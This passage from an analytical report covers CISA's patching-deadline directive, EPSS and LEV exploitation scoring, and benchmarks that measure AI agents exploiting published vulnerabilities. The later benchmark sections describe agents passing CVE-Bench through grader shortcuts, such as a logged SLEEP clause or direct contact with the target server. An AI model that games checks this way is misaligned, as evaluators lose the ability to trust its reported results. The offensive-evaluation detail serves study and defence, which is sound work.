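| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
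| No | Yes | Total | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and forensic triage |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic triage | 3 days and forensic triage |

Answering yes to Automatable makes the outcome stricter in six of the eight combinations of the other variables, including all four in which the flaw is not in the KEV catalog of vulnerabilities known to be exploited. The two exceptions are a KEV flaw with partial impact on an unexposed machine, which gets 14 days either way, and a KEV flaw with total impact on an exposed machine, which already gets the strictest outcome. Changing KEV status alters the outcome in all eight cases, changing exposure alters it in six, and changing technical impact alters it in five.

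Whether a flaw is automatable can matter even where the deadline is the same either way. The directive lets agencies take a machine off the internet, which changes "publicly exposed" to no and may extend the deadline. For a KEV flaw with total impact, the deadline goes from three days to 14 only if the flaw isn't automatable. Otherwise, the agency still has three days and still has to do the triage.

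Two vulnerabilities published on the same day in May 2026 show how CISA's answers affect the deadline. CISA marked CVE-2026-7262, which lets anyone on the network crash a type of PHP server, as automatable, with partial impact. It marked CVE-2025-14179 as not automatable, with total impact, according to *CVE-2025-14179 (GCVE-0-2025-14179)* (2026), a record republished with CISA's answers by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. CISA recorded no exploitation of either. If neither is in KEV, the deadline for both is 14 days on an exposed machine. On an internal machine, the flaw that only crashes a server must be fixed within 60 days, while the one that gives total control can wait for the next upgrade. The directive puts ease of attack ahead of damage here, which makes sense if the concern is attacks that spread without human help.

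### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used to run a large share of the world's websites, patched two flaws that let strangers run code on web servers without logging in. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*, OpenAI said a researcher had found a critical PHP flaw using its model GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the security company Wiz had independently discovered both flaws. CISA added both flaws to KEV on 26 October. The entries gave agencies until 29 October to patch them and called for forensic triage, MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* reported.

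It was disputed whether attackers could automate the whole attack. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* quotes Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, as saying that its network saw thousands of attempts in the hours before the announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours after it. Attackers evidently had no trouble finding servers and sending them requests. But the security company CrowdStrike had seen only probing and failed attempts by 23 October. It said that a reliable attack required adapting the exploit to the target's PHP version, application and supporting software, and that a single exploit that worked on every PHP server was unlikely. It did expect attackers to develop reliable exploits for certain common configurations, such as widely used container images (ready-made software packages that run identically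 on many machines).

An analyst could use CrowdStrike's findings to argue for either answer. CERT/CC lists adapting the exploit by hand for each target as one reason to answer no. A single exploit that works on thousands of identical containers seems closer to a yes, and CERT/CC does not say what share of installations an attack must cover.

If running code on the server counts as total control, the dispute made no difference to exposed servers once CISA had listed the flaws, because the table gives agencies three days with triage whether the answer is yes or no. Before the listing, the answer would have changed the deadline. If the full table had been in force on 21 October, an agency that recorded the flaws that day would have had until 24 October to patch them if the answer was yes, and until 4 November if it was no. For PHP servers on internal networks, the answer mattered even after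 the listing, because a yes meant three days and a no meant 14.

### Whether three days is feasible

At one large civilian agency that CISA analysed but did not name, about 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day window and about 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Butera argues that the directive lets agencies save effort on the deferred flaws and use it on the urgent few. He told reporters that CISA had discussed the new timelines with several agencies beforehand, and that it had rejected a 24-hour deadline because it wanted one that agencies could meet. CISA can also help agencies with the triage.

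Beardsley accepted the need for speed but was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could patch in three days. He also expected three-day deadlines to come up often, according to CyberScoop. That is compatible with the 1% figure, because a hypothetical agency with 500,000 instances of vulnerabilities on its machines would have 5,000 in that 1%, and new flaws keep appearing. 0dayNews counted 75 KEV due dates in the 60 days before 5 December, more than one a day, although the time allowed for patching may have varied.

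Wiley called the timelines "bordering on unrealistic" and noted that a three-day deadline assumes a patch or another mitigation is already available. Installing a patch can also take a while. In Security Magazine, one practitioner listed what a large organisation has to do first, including finding the affected machines, testing that the patch breaks nothing, and agreeing on an outage with the system's users. Federal deadlines had previously averaged two to three weeks, and agencies have lost staff and money in the administration's cuts.

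The directive lets an agency decommission a machine or remove the flaw by other means instead of patching, and CISA tells agencies to get in touch about special cases where a patch would cause severe difficulty. BOD 22-01 did not penalise agencies for missing deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, and the new directive contains no penalty either. It relies on regular reporting to CISA, which reports once a year to the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Office of Management and Budget and the National Cyber Director. Agencies may often miss the three-day deadline, but even then they would probably patch faster than the 43-day median in Verizon's data.

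### Whether CISA has an answer for every flaw

CISA seems to publish its three answers for fewer than half of CVEs, although the directive says it does so "for every CVE ID" through services such as Vulnrichment. Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* puts the coverage at 45.8%, and Tenable counted just over 154,000 CVEs with CISA's answers. The two figures are consistent if there are about 336,000 CVEs in total. Garrity's company and Tenable both sell products that fill the gap, but anyone can check such counts against the public data.

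The harm from this gap depends on which flaws lack an answer. Vulnrichment started in 2024, so the missing answers are probably mostly for older CVEs. Many of those flaws will be on internal machines and absent from KEV, and for such flaws the Automatable answer determines whether the deadline is 60 days or the next upgrade. CISA gives agencies some guidance on working out the answer themselves, though Wiley warns that the information may be incomplete or hard to verify.

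CISA's answers for a new flaw may arrive after the deadline for patching it. Its answers for CVE-2025-14179 are dated 11 May 2026, four days after the flaw became public. One record isn't enough to establish the usual delay. But if an exposed flaw is automatable and gives total control, an agency that finds it on the day it becomes public has to finish patching before answers with a four-day delay would arrive.

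FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, has a new rule called "Assume It's Automatable", which requires cloud providers to treat every flaw as automatable unless they have evidence against it (FedRAMP, 2026). The rule resembles CERT/CC's advice to assume yes when nothing is known, and it goes further than the directive. If CISA has not said whether a flaw is automatable, a provider must therefore start by assuming that it is, while an agency with the same flaw on its own server might reasonably decide that it is not.

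FedRAMP had planned to make its new vulnerability rules mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. Because of the directive, it brought the date forward to 7 December 2026. Providers that aren't ready can keep their certification under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it. The rules allow a provider to leave a flaw in place if other defences stop attackers from automating the attack or reaching the flaw from the internet.

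Outside the federal government, the directive is only a recommendation. Garrity told CyberScoop that India and the United Kingdom have issued similar guidance, but CyberScoop's report does not name the documents or specify whether either uses automation as a variable.

### One flaw at a time

The table sets a deadline for each flaw separately, but attackers often use several in a row. Verma and Hindman, of the security vendor Securin, illustrate this with two flaws not in KEV. One is a memory error in IBM HTTP Server that lets attackers run code on an internet-facing machine. The other is in Kerberos, the system that Windows networks use to check identities, and lets an intruder already inside the network gain more privileges. By using both, an attacker can get from the internet to control of the whole network. Verma and Hindman say that each flaw on its own gets a deferred deadline.

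That is only half right, because a flaw can get a short deadline without a KEV listing. If running code on the IBM server counts as total control, the agency has 14 days to fix the exposed server, or three if the flaw is automatable. The Kerberos flaw is a better example. On an internal machine, it can wait for the next upgrade if attackers cannot automate its use, but must be fixed within 60 days if they can. An agency could fix the IBM server on time and still leave the Kerberos flaw in place for an intruder who finds another way in.

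Verma and Hindman also argue that the directive omits SSVC's advice to consider chains. But the directive uses SSVC's definition of Automatable, so an analyst can still answer yes for an internal flaw that attackers can reliably reach through another one. For the Kerberos flaw, that answer would only change the deadline from the next upgrade to 60 days. Verma and Hindman want a machine with both flaws to get the shorter of the two flaws' deadlines, which the table doesn't allow.

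CISA says it concentrates on the edge of the network because attackers who get inside mostly move around using stolen passwords and badly configured systems. It says agencies can counter this better with stronger logins and by dividing up their networks, as quoted in Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026). The deferrals depend heavily on this argument, because every deferred flaw is on a machine that outsiders cannot reach directly. But the argument describes what attackers mostly do now, and they may rely on passwords partly because exploits for internal systems take more work.

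### Revising the deadlines

The directive commits CISA to a formal, data-driven reassessment of the deadlines every fiscal year. CISA must also keep studying individual cases to determine whether "technological or adversarial advances warrant further reductions in timelines". This clause mentions only reductions, so CISA evidently expected that any change prompted by new technology would shorten the deadlines.

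None of the four variables concerns AI, so releasing a more capable model does not by itself change any deadline. CISA can respond by shortening the times in the table, which affects every flaw in the changed row, or by changing its Automatable answer for individual flaws. The PHP entries of late October 2026 still used the three-day window from June.

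## Scores that estimate exploitation from data

Attackers may ignore an automatable flaw because they have many others to choose from. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses data on past attacks to score each CVE daily. The score is the estimated probability that somebody will observe attackers exploiting the CVE within the next 30 days. The security company Empirical Security generates the scores, and FIRST, the industry body that maintains CVSS, publishes them, according to the company's *EPSS Models*. CISA's directive does not use EPSS, but more than 120 security vendors have built it into their products.

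### How EPSS works

The makers of EPSS count any evidence of an attempt as exploitation, whether or not the attempt worked, according to *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a white paper by Mell and Spring (2025) from the US standards agency NIST. By that definition, even the failed attempts on the PHP flaws of October 2026 were exploitation. An attempt that no sensor records is not counted, even if it succeeds.

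The records come from a few companies that monitor their customers' networks for attacks. The model is trained on information about many flaws, each labelled by whether attacks on it followed. It learns which features tend to go with attacks, and its makers then apply it to current information. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) lists the main inputs as the vendor, the age of the flaw, words in its description, its CVSS metrics, mentions of it online and publicly available exploit code. The first version of EPSS had 16 variables and could run in a spreadsheet, while the third had about 1,500. Version 4, from 2025, added sources such as reports from the bug-reporting platform HackerOne and information on which flaws Shodan scans for.

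EPSS's developers deliberately left past attacks on a flaw out of the model's inputs. When they tried including them, the model gave very low scores to every flaw without recorded attacks, because it treated the lack of a record as if no attack had happened. As a result of leaving them out, a flaw can have a low score while attackers are known to be using it. FIRST advises ignoring EPSS wherever there is evidence of exploitation, and Mell and Spring reproduce this advice.

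### Traces of automation

Neither Koscinski and colleagues nor Empirical Security lists Automatable among the inputs to EPSS. Version 4 began using the data that other organisations add to CVE records, which includes CISA's Automatable answers. But Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* describes this data as a backup source for product names and CVSS values.

Automation affects the score only indirectly. FIRST gives two examples of inputs: whether attackers can exploit the flaw remotely and whether it lets them run code. An analyst would use the same facts to argue for a yes on Automatable. Published exploit code is another indirect sign of automation, since other attackers can build it into their tools. The attack records probably overrepresent automated attacks too, because someone who scans the whole internet will reach many sensors, while someone who breaks into one law firm by hand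 may not reach any.

Nobody can work out a flaw's Automatable value from its EPSS score, because a flaw that dozens of people exploit by hand can have the same score as one that a worm exploits. If an AI agent writes an exploit in private, the exploit won't affect the score until somebody publishes the code, talks about it or uses it where a sensor can record the attempt.

### Measured performance

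Empirical Security compares patching strategies on three measures. *Effort* is the share of all CVEs that an organisation would fix under a strategy. *Efficiency*, the precision described earlier, is the share of those fixes that address flaws attackers try to exploit in the following 30 days. *Coverage*, the recall described earlier, is the share of such flaws that the organisation would fix. For EPSS version 4, the company set the threshold so that coverage roughly matched that of a common rule, fixing every CVE with a CVSS score of 7 or higher.

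| | CVSS 7 or higher | EPSS above the matching threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 50.7% | 6% |
| Efficiency | about 6% | 47% |
| Coverage | 74.6% | roughly the same |

Of about 239,000 scored CVEs, the CVSS rule requires fixing about 121,000 and the EPSS rule about 14,000. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), the paper on EPSS version 3, reported a similar reduction, to one-eighth of the effort required by a comparable CVSS strategy.

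Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announces the current version, version 5, for 15 June 2026, five days after CISA's directive, and reports that it scores more than 318,000 CVEs. On the same data from May 2026, version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514 for how well they ranked exploited flaws above the others. A random ranking would score about 0.025 and a perfect one 1. These scores measure the quality of the ranking, not the share of forecasts that come true. The company also recalibrated the probabilities. In a well-calibrated system, attackers exploit about one in ten of the flaws that are given a probability of 0.10.

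These results come from the company that builds the model and sells services around it. Koscinski and colleagues note that FIRST does not share the underlying data or the model, although anyone with their own attack records can check the published scores. The figures also pool all CVEs, most of them years old, so they do not show how EPSS performs in the first days after a notice, when the Larkpost analyst has to decide.

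### NIST's estimate of past exploitation

EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Mell and Spring proposed a metric, Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), that combines a flaw's past EPSS scores to estimate the probability that attackers have already exploited it. Spring, who also led the SSVC report, had been wary of EPSS in 2022, when he wrote a post on version 2 for CERT/CC titled *Probably Don't Rely on EPSS Yet*.

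The calculation divides the time since the flaw's first EPSS score into windows of 30 days and takes the score from the first day of each. If p₁ is the score for the first window, the chance that the flaw gets through that window without an observed attack is 1 − p₁. Multiplying these chances gives the probability that it gets through all n windows, and LEV is the remainder:

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

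Suppose Larkpost's flaw has an EPSS score of 0.05 at the start of each of six windows. The chance of no observed attack is 0.95⁶, or about 0.74, so LEV is at least 0.26. If the last window has run for only 15 days, its score is halved and the result falls to about 0.25. Over a long period, low scores can produce a high LEV. For CVE-2023-1730, a flaw in a WordPress plugin, EPSS never exceeded 0.16 in any of the 20 windows, but LEV came to 0.70.

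The formula has a "greater than or equal" sign because Mell and Spring consider EPSS scores too low for flaws that attackers have already used. An earlier attack shows that the flaw is useful, that somebody has a working exploit, and that attackers can reach vulnerable machines. These facts make another attack more likely, but EPSS leaves them out.

Multiplying the scores in this way assumes that each month is an independent chance of attack. Mell and Spring list this among the possible errors and warn that the formula could amplify small errors if they depend on one another. The problem may be worse than they suggest. If 100 flaws have identical inputs to the model, and attackers use only the same five every month, a score of 0.05 is correct for every flaw in every month. After six months, attackers have still exploited only 5% of the flaws, but the formula gives 26% or more. LEV is then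 far above the true value, so it is not a lower bound.

Mell and Spring avoid this problem by reading each score as the probability of exploitation for a flaw that nobody has attacked yet. But a score that leaves past attacks out of its inputs is instead an average over similar flaws, including those that attackers already use. Attackers do seem to return to the same flaws. Empirical Security counts about 12,000 exploited vulnerabilities a month, and if these were different each month, attackers would exploit all 239,000 in 20 months.

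LEV's overall results are plausible for newer flaws. In January 2025, it implied that attackers had exploited about 1,006 (1.5%) of the 66,125 CVEs published since version 3 of EPSS began in March 2023. For all 273,979 CVEs, it implied 14.6%, but Mell and Spring cite an earlier study that put the share at 5%. They explain that the older EPSS data contain more errors.

Mell and Spring acknowledge that LEV has had little testing. Its margin of error is unknown because checking it would require records of when attackers first exploited each flaw, and no such records are public. NIST was looking for companies that could supply them. A list of all flaws with an LEV above 0.1 misses at least 40% of CISA's KEV catalog, so Mell and Spring say LEV cannot replace such catalogs. They suggest using it to find flaws that a catalog may have missed. They also suggest giving each flaw the highest of three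 numbers: its EPSS score, its LEV, and 1 if it is in the catalog.

### A forecast and an argument

On the day after the Larkpost notice, nobody has published a working exploit and few people outside the legal profession have heard of the product, so the flaw's EPSS score would probably be low. The analyst may still answer yes to Automatable after sketching how a machine could do all four steps. Both can be right, because attackers may never exploit a flaw that they could exploit by machine.

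People can check EPSS against events. If attackers exploit far more than a tenth of the flaws scoring 0.10, the scores are too low. Months without attacks don't disprove a yes on Automatable, since it means only that automation is possible. But a colleague who disagrees with the analyst can point to the weak step, for instance by showing that ASLR defeats the exploit. It's not possible to dispute an EPSS score this way, because it is calculated from more than a thousand variables and comes with no argument to examine.

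EPSS also depends on who the usual attackers are. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, found very low scores for the kind of equipment used in power substations, and explain that criminals have trouble making money from it. Those scores would do little to reassure a grid operator worried about a hostile state. To get more useful numbers, they extended the 30-day scores to a year with the same multiplication that LEV uses, which turns 1% into about 11% and rests on an assumption they call naive.

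### Comparisons on the same vulnerabilities

Koscinski and colleagues applied four systems to 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed in its monthly updates over four months of 2024. The systems were CVSS, SSVC, EPSS and an academic "Exploitability Index", which combines a neural network's analysis of the vulnerability's description with the product's history of exploited flaws. (Hellsten and colleagues, who summarise the study, mistake it for Microsoft's own index.) Agreement between the systems was weak on every statistical measure the researchers tried. Only five vulnerabilities were in the top 100 of all four systems. Four random lists of 100 would share about half a vulnerability on average, so five is better than chance, but an organisation that switched systems would still get very different priorities.

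CVSS, SSVC and the academic index put so many flaws in their high-priority groups that they give little help in choosing among them, while EPSS put very few there. Of the flaws that later entered KEV, fewer than 20% had ever scored above 0.5 on EPSS beforehand, and about 22% had no EPSS score before they were exploited. Koscinski and colleagues conclude that EPSS rarely predicted exploitation, while CVSS tended to give higher severity scores to the flaws that attackers later exploited.

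That conclusion is too harsh on EPSS. Any one flaw is unlikely to be attacked, so even a good forecast will seldom put the chance above 50%, and organisations that use EPSS can choose a much lower threshold. CVSS catches many exploited flaws because it rates more than half of all flaws 7 or higher. The 22% without a score are a more serious problem, but no system that depends on a CVE, including CISA's Automatable answers, can help before the CVE exists.

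Hellsten and colleagues compared CVSS, EPSS and SSVC with IronMiner, a commercial score from Lockheed Martin, on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power-grid network that attackers hit in 2015. They again found strong disagreement among the scores. Several of the team work for Lockheed Martin. IronMiner reportedly identifies 87.3% of the high-threat flaws in KEV, but the company trained it to predict whether a flaw is in KEV, so the figure partly measures how well it reproduces its training labels.

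They also summarise two earlier studies. Tan and colleagues compared roughly 132,000 CVSS-scored vulnerabilities with 270,000 EPSS records and found no clear correlation between severity and the likelihood of exploitation. Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 professional users of CVSS, who disagreed with one another and sometimes with their own earlier ratings. Part of the disagreement between scoring systems therefore comes from the people who assign the scores, but most of it probably arises because severity, likelihood and urgency are different things.

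None of these results isolates Automatable. SSVC's final label combines it with several other answers, so a poor match between SSVC and EPSS could come from any of them. There seems to be no published test of Automatable alone, though CISA's data would allow one. A researcher could take the flaws that CISA rated before any attack was known and compare how often attackers later exploited those marked yes and those marked no. If the shares were 4% and 1%, Automatable would be a useful predictor, even though 96% of the flaws marked yes had seen no attack. The test will get harder as the directive takes effect, because agencies will patch the flaws marked yes sooner, which may discourage attacks on them.

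### The dispute over EPSS in 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong abilities in finding and exploiting flaws. Days later, Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) advised defenders to patch everything in KEV immediately and then "Use EPSS to prioritize the rest", starting with flaws above a threshold of their choice. It also advised them to plan for about ten times as many findings. VentureBeat's *Claude Mythos exposed a hard truth* proposed an EPSS threshold of 0.088 as part of a scheme that also uses KEV and CVSS, and claimed that the scheme covers 85.6% of exploited flaws. If EPSS scores are well calibrated, a flaw at that threshold has a 91% chance of not being attacked in the next month.

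In CSO Online's *Anthropic bets on EPSS for the coming bug surge* (2026), Ramy Houssaini of Cloudflare rejected the advice and called both CVSS and EPSS "fundamentally outdated". He argued that EPSS relies on lagging 30-day historical data while AI has cut the time to an exploit to minutes, so organisations should move to real-time defence, which Cloudflare sells. The 30 days are the period that EPSS forecasts, not the age of its data, but he is right that the model relies on past attacks.

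The makers of EPSS mostly addressed the number of flaws. Ed Bellis, the chief executive of Empirical Security, pointed out that a machine can score every CVE daily, whereas NIST had just cut back the work its staff do on CVE records because there were too many. Michael Roytman, the company's co-founder and one of the original creators of EPSS, compared EPSS to a weather forecast that tells people when to carry an umbrella. In O'Reilly's *Predict, Don't Enumerate*, he argued that organisations should set patching deadlines by probability and exposure instead of severity. These are good replies to that problem, but they do not deal with an exploit that appears within hours.

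A score can lag in two ways, and the first is by arriving late. A score that changes once a day is no use against a rush like the one on the PHP flaws, which took only hours. Empirical Security sells hourly updates, which shorten the delay but don't remove it. Anthropic says in its own guide that exploits can appear within hours of a patch, and it recommends patching internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available. In the guide, EPSS is for sorting the remaining backlog, so Anthropic and Houssaini disagree less than they appear to.

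The other kind of lag is harder to fix, because the patterns the model has learned may stop holding. AI may help most with flaws that used to take too much skilled work to be worth attacking, and a model trained on earlier attackers would rank those flaws low. If AI instead made every flaw equally more likely to be exploited, the ranking would stay useful and only the probabilities would need adjusting. There is little evidence so far. Empirical Security reported that version 3 lost only a little accuracy over its two years in use, but those years ended well before Mythos. Version 5's makers tested it on data from May 2026, only a month after the announcement.

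Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part* agrees with Anthropic's advice but concedes another limit, which is that EPSS is a global model with no information about what an organisation runs, which machines outsiders can reach, or what defences are in place. A firm that has Larkpost on the open internet sees the same score as one that keeps it on an internal network. Empirical Security sells models trained on a customer's own network to fill this gap. CISA's directive covers part of it with a simpler check of whether each machine is publicly exposed.

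Many of the flaws that AI finds will have no EPSS score, because EPSS scores only flaws with a CVE identifier. Roytman told CSO Online that flaws in an organisation's own applications and cloud settings have no shared identifier of this kind. James Robinson, the security chief at Netskope, said in the same article that EPSS could be extremely useful for such flaws. It is hard to see how, since EPSS cannot score them.

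## Testing an AI agent that starts from a public vulnerability notice

An exploit that an AI agent could write, but that nobody has written yet, doesn't appear in the data behind an EPSS score. An evaluator can look for one by giving an agent the notice and a vulnerable copy of the software, then seeing whether the agent breaks in. For Larkpost, the agent would get the text of the CVE record, perhaps also the patch and the source code, and the address of a Larkpost server inside a sealed test network. It would then have to produce an effect that the evaluator can verify, such as reading a secret file on the server. This is fairly close to what attackers do between a flaw's publication and the first attacks on it, but it leaves out reconnaissance because the evaluator supplies the address.

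### Choices that move the score

Evaluators first have to choose the CVEs. They mostly use open-source software, because they need to obtain and run the vulnerable version, so Larkpost will probably never appear in a public test set if its vendor keeps the source code secret. Evaluators also drop flaws that they cannot reproduce, which probably raises scores, since agents would tend to struggle with those flaws too. A model may have read about an old flaw, or even its exploit, in training. OpenAI therefore built an internal test from recently disclosed high-severity flaws, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI says that its model GPT-6 Astra found two zero-days during that test and used them in its attack, so a test built from known flaws can also measure discovery.

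The agent's starting information can include a short description, the patch, the source code or a proof of concept, and each addition usually makes the task easier. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a set of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, gives the agent all of these except the proof of concept. Attackers have the same material for any open-source product. For a closed-source one, they have only the notice and the versions of the program from before and after the patch, which they can compare.

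The test also needs a vulnerable server. If researchers build it, the score depends only on the attack. An agent that has to build the server itself may fail because an old software package is no longer available for download, a problem that would not hinder an attack on a live server.

An agent's score can depend heavily on how the test defines success. Crashing Larkpost is much easier than reading its files, so a test that accepts a crash gives higher scores. A person, another language model or a program can check whether the agent succeeded, and all three make mistakes.

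Finally, evaluators decide how many attempts the agent gets. If pᵢ is the chance that the agent exploits flaw i in one attempt, the expected share of N flaws that it exploits at least once in k independent attempts is

pass@k = (1/N) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ].

If a test counts a flaw as exploited when any of five attempts succeeds, an agent with a 20% chance on every flaw scores 67%, while an agent that always exploits the same fifth of the flaws and never the rest scores 20%. This scoring is reasonable for writing an exploit, because an attacker can practise on a private copy and has to succeed only once, but on a live server each failed attempt may alert the defenders.

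### GPT-4 and fifteen flaws

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested agents on 15 one-day flaws in websites, container software and Python packages. Fourteen came from CVE records and one from an academic paper. The scaffold was only 91 lines of code and let the model browse websites, run commands, edit files, execute code and search the web.

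With the CVE description, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) in at least one of five attempts. It succeeded in 40% of individual attempts. Nine other models, including GPT-3.5, exploited none. Two open-source vulnerability scanners also found none, though the researchers could not run them on several of the flaws. GPT-4 failed on one flaw because the agent could not operate the website's menus, and on the other because the flaw's detailed description was in Chinese while the prompt was in English.

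Without the description, GPT-4 exploited one of the 15 flaws (7%). Fang and colleagues concluded that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it, but their data only partly support this. Even without the description, the agent identified the right flaw in a third of the cases, which would be five, but it exploited only one of those. With the description, it exploited nearly all of the 15. The description must therefore have done more than identify the flaw. It probably also helped the agent locate the faulty part of the program and gave it something to search for online. The agent without a description also tended to settle on one type of attack and never go back to try another.

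The gap between the two results is too large to be due to chance, even with only 15 flaws. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 96% for the 87% result and from about 1% to 30% for the lower one. Both intervals are calculated as if the 15 flaws were a random sample of all flaws, but the researchers could use only flaws in open-source software that they managed to reproduce. The 87% is therefore weak evidence about vulnerabilities in general.

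Public exploits are a more serious problem, because an agent with web search can look up a published exploit and adapt it. Memory can't explain the result, since 11 of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended and the agent exploited nine of those. An agent that adapts published exploits would still worry anyone running an unpatched server, since attackers can search the web too. But whether the agent needs a published exploit matters more to the Larkpost analyst, who has to decide the day after the notice, when there may be none to copy.

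### CVE-Bench

Some of the same researchers soon built a larger and stricter test. In *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) criticised the earlier collections for containing few vulnerabilities and checking only one type of attack for each. Kang (2025), who worked on both projects, argued in a talk of the same title that unrepresentative test sets had made earlier claims about AI and real-world flaws unreliable.

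CVE-Bench contains 40 flaws in open-source web applications, all published between 1 May and 14 June 2024 with a "critical" CVSS score of at least 9. Many are in content-management systems such as WordPress and its plugins, and seven are in AI software. Zhu and colleagues built a working copy of each application and wrote or reproduced an exploit for each flaw to prove it could be attacked. This took between 5 and 24 person-hours per flaw. Fang and colleagues had assumed half an hour of expert time per flaw when they estimated that GPT-4 was 2.8 times cheaper than a human, but that half hour presumably left out the work of building a server.

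The agent succeeds if it achieves any one of eight goals:

- making the website unresponsive
- reading files on the server
- creating a file on the server
- reading a secret table in the database
- changing the database
- logging in as the administrator
- giving an ordinary account more privileges
- making the server contact a forbidden address

In the zero-day version of each task, the agent gets the website's address and this list of goals. In the one-day version, it also gets the published description of the flaw, which can reveal a lot. For one flaw in Spin, a tool for running web applications, the description named the part of a request that attackers could control. The agent first contacted the wrong port, corrected the mistake, and succeeded with a single request.

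Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-4o in three scaffolds, with up to 30 steps per attempt and five attempts per task. Their paper reports the best score inconsistently. The abstract and introduction give 13%, which the introduction describes as a one-day score, but the results section and conclusion give 13% for the zero-day tasks and 25% for the one-day tasks. The *CVE-Bench* conference slides also give "up to 13%", without separating the two. The results section discusses the scores in most detail, so the correct one-day figure is probably 25%, or 10 of 40 flaws.

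Even 25% is far below the 87% of the year before, although GPT-4o was the newer model. The difference presumably comes from the choice of flaws and the stricter grading. The scaffold also affected the score. According to the introduction, the scaffold from an earlier benchmark, Cybench, reached only 2.5% on the one-day tasks, or a single flaw. It suited puzzles with a clear target better than open-ended exploration of a website. Another scaffold, T-Agent, used several specialised agents and sqlmap, an existing program that automates attacks on databases, so its results partly reflect what sqlmap can do.

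With five attempts, the AutoGPT scaffold unexpectedly did better without the description than with it. The researchers read its logs and found that it had sometimes exploited an easier flaw than the one in the CVE record. In a payroll program, for example, it got in through the login form, while the CVE concerned a different page. The grader counted this as a success. The agent had indeed broken into the program, but the score doesn't strictly measure whether an agent can exploit a *given* CVE.

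### Faults in the grading

An automatic grader can count a failed attack as a success. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote a checklist for tests of AI agents and applied it to ten popular ones. Seven had faulty methods for checking whether the agent had succeeded, and seven had faults in the tasks, such as shortcuts that let an agent pass without the ability being tested. The team then used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench.

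The worst fault concerned time-based SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query and infers the database's contents from how long the server takes to reply. The commands include SLEEP, which tells the database to pause. CVE-Bench's grader checked whether a SLEEP clause appeared in the database's log. But the log records a query's text even if the database never executes the SLEEP clause, so an agent could pass without extracting any data. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang explain in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that the new version requires the agent to retrieve data from a particular column. The change affected nine tasks.

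Another fault affected three tasks in which the agent had to make the web application contact a forbidden server. The agent was on the same internal network as that server and could contact it directly, and the grader counted this as a success. The researchers became suspicious when an agent running on GPT-4o kept passing one of these tasks, which should have required it to build a malicious web server. Version 2.0 lets only the web application contact the forbidden server.

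The developers also made smaller corrections of the same kind. Two tasks had treated a failed login as a success, and the payroll task had let anyone open the administrator's page without a password. Several flaws were in the same version of one AI program, so the developers restricted each copy to stop agents from solving all of the tasks the same way. They also stopped writing fixed secrets into the tasks, in case those secrets ended up in later models' training data.

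It is unclear how much the faults inflated the scores. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang report that success rates fell by up to 32.5% after the SLEEP correction and by up to 10% after the network correction. In the checklist paper, Zhu and colleagues describe the overall reduction as 33% "in absolute terms", meaning percentage points. But correcting nine of the 40 tasks could lower a score for the whole set by at most 22.5 points, and the original 25% score could not have fallen by 33 points. The 33% figure may be a relative change or come from a subset of the tasks.

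Graders can also undercount successful attacks. In *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap*, Bulanek (2026) reports that on several targets the grader crashed and the test software recorded the run as a failed attack. Bulanek's company, Penetrify, was evaluating its own agent on the benchmark, so it has an interest in the claim, but other researchers could check it fairly easily by looking for server errors in their own logs. CVE-Bench's developers acknowledge that the grader also misses any successful attack outside the eight goals.

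### Scores on the corrected version

*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on CVE-Bench 2.1, a later revision, running the same simple scaffold 16 times on each task. The table gives the share of the 40 flaws that each model exploited.

| Model | One-day, one attempt | One-day, 16 attempts | Zero-day, one attempt | Zero-day, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.9% | 27.5% | 13.0% | 15.0% |
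| Kimi-K2.5 | 26.1% | 37.5% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 15.8% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.8% | 27.5% | 14.7% | 15.0% |

The description adds 2 to 8 percentage points in a single attempt and 12.5 to 17.5 points with 16 attempts. Repeated attempts seem to help mainly when the agent knows what it is looking for, while an agent without the description keeps exploiting the same few flaws. Both gains are much smaller than the 80-point gap in Fang and colleagues' study.

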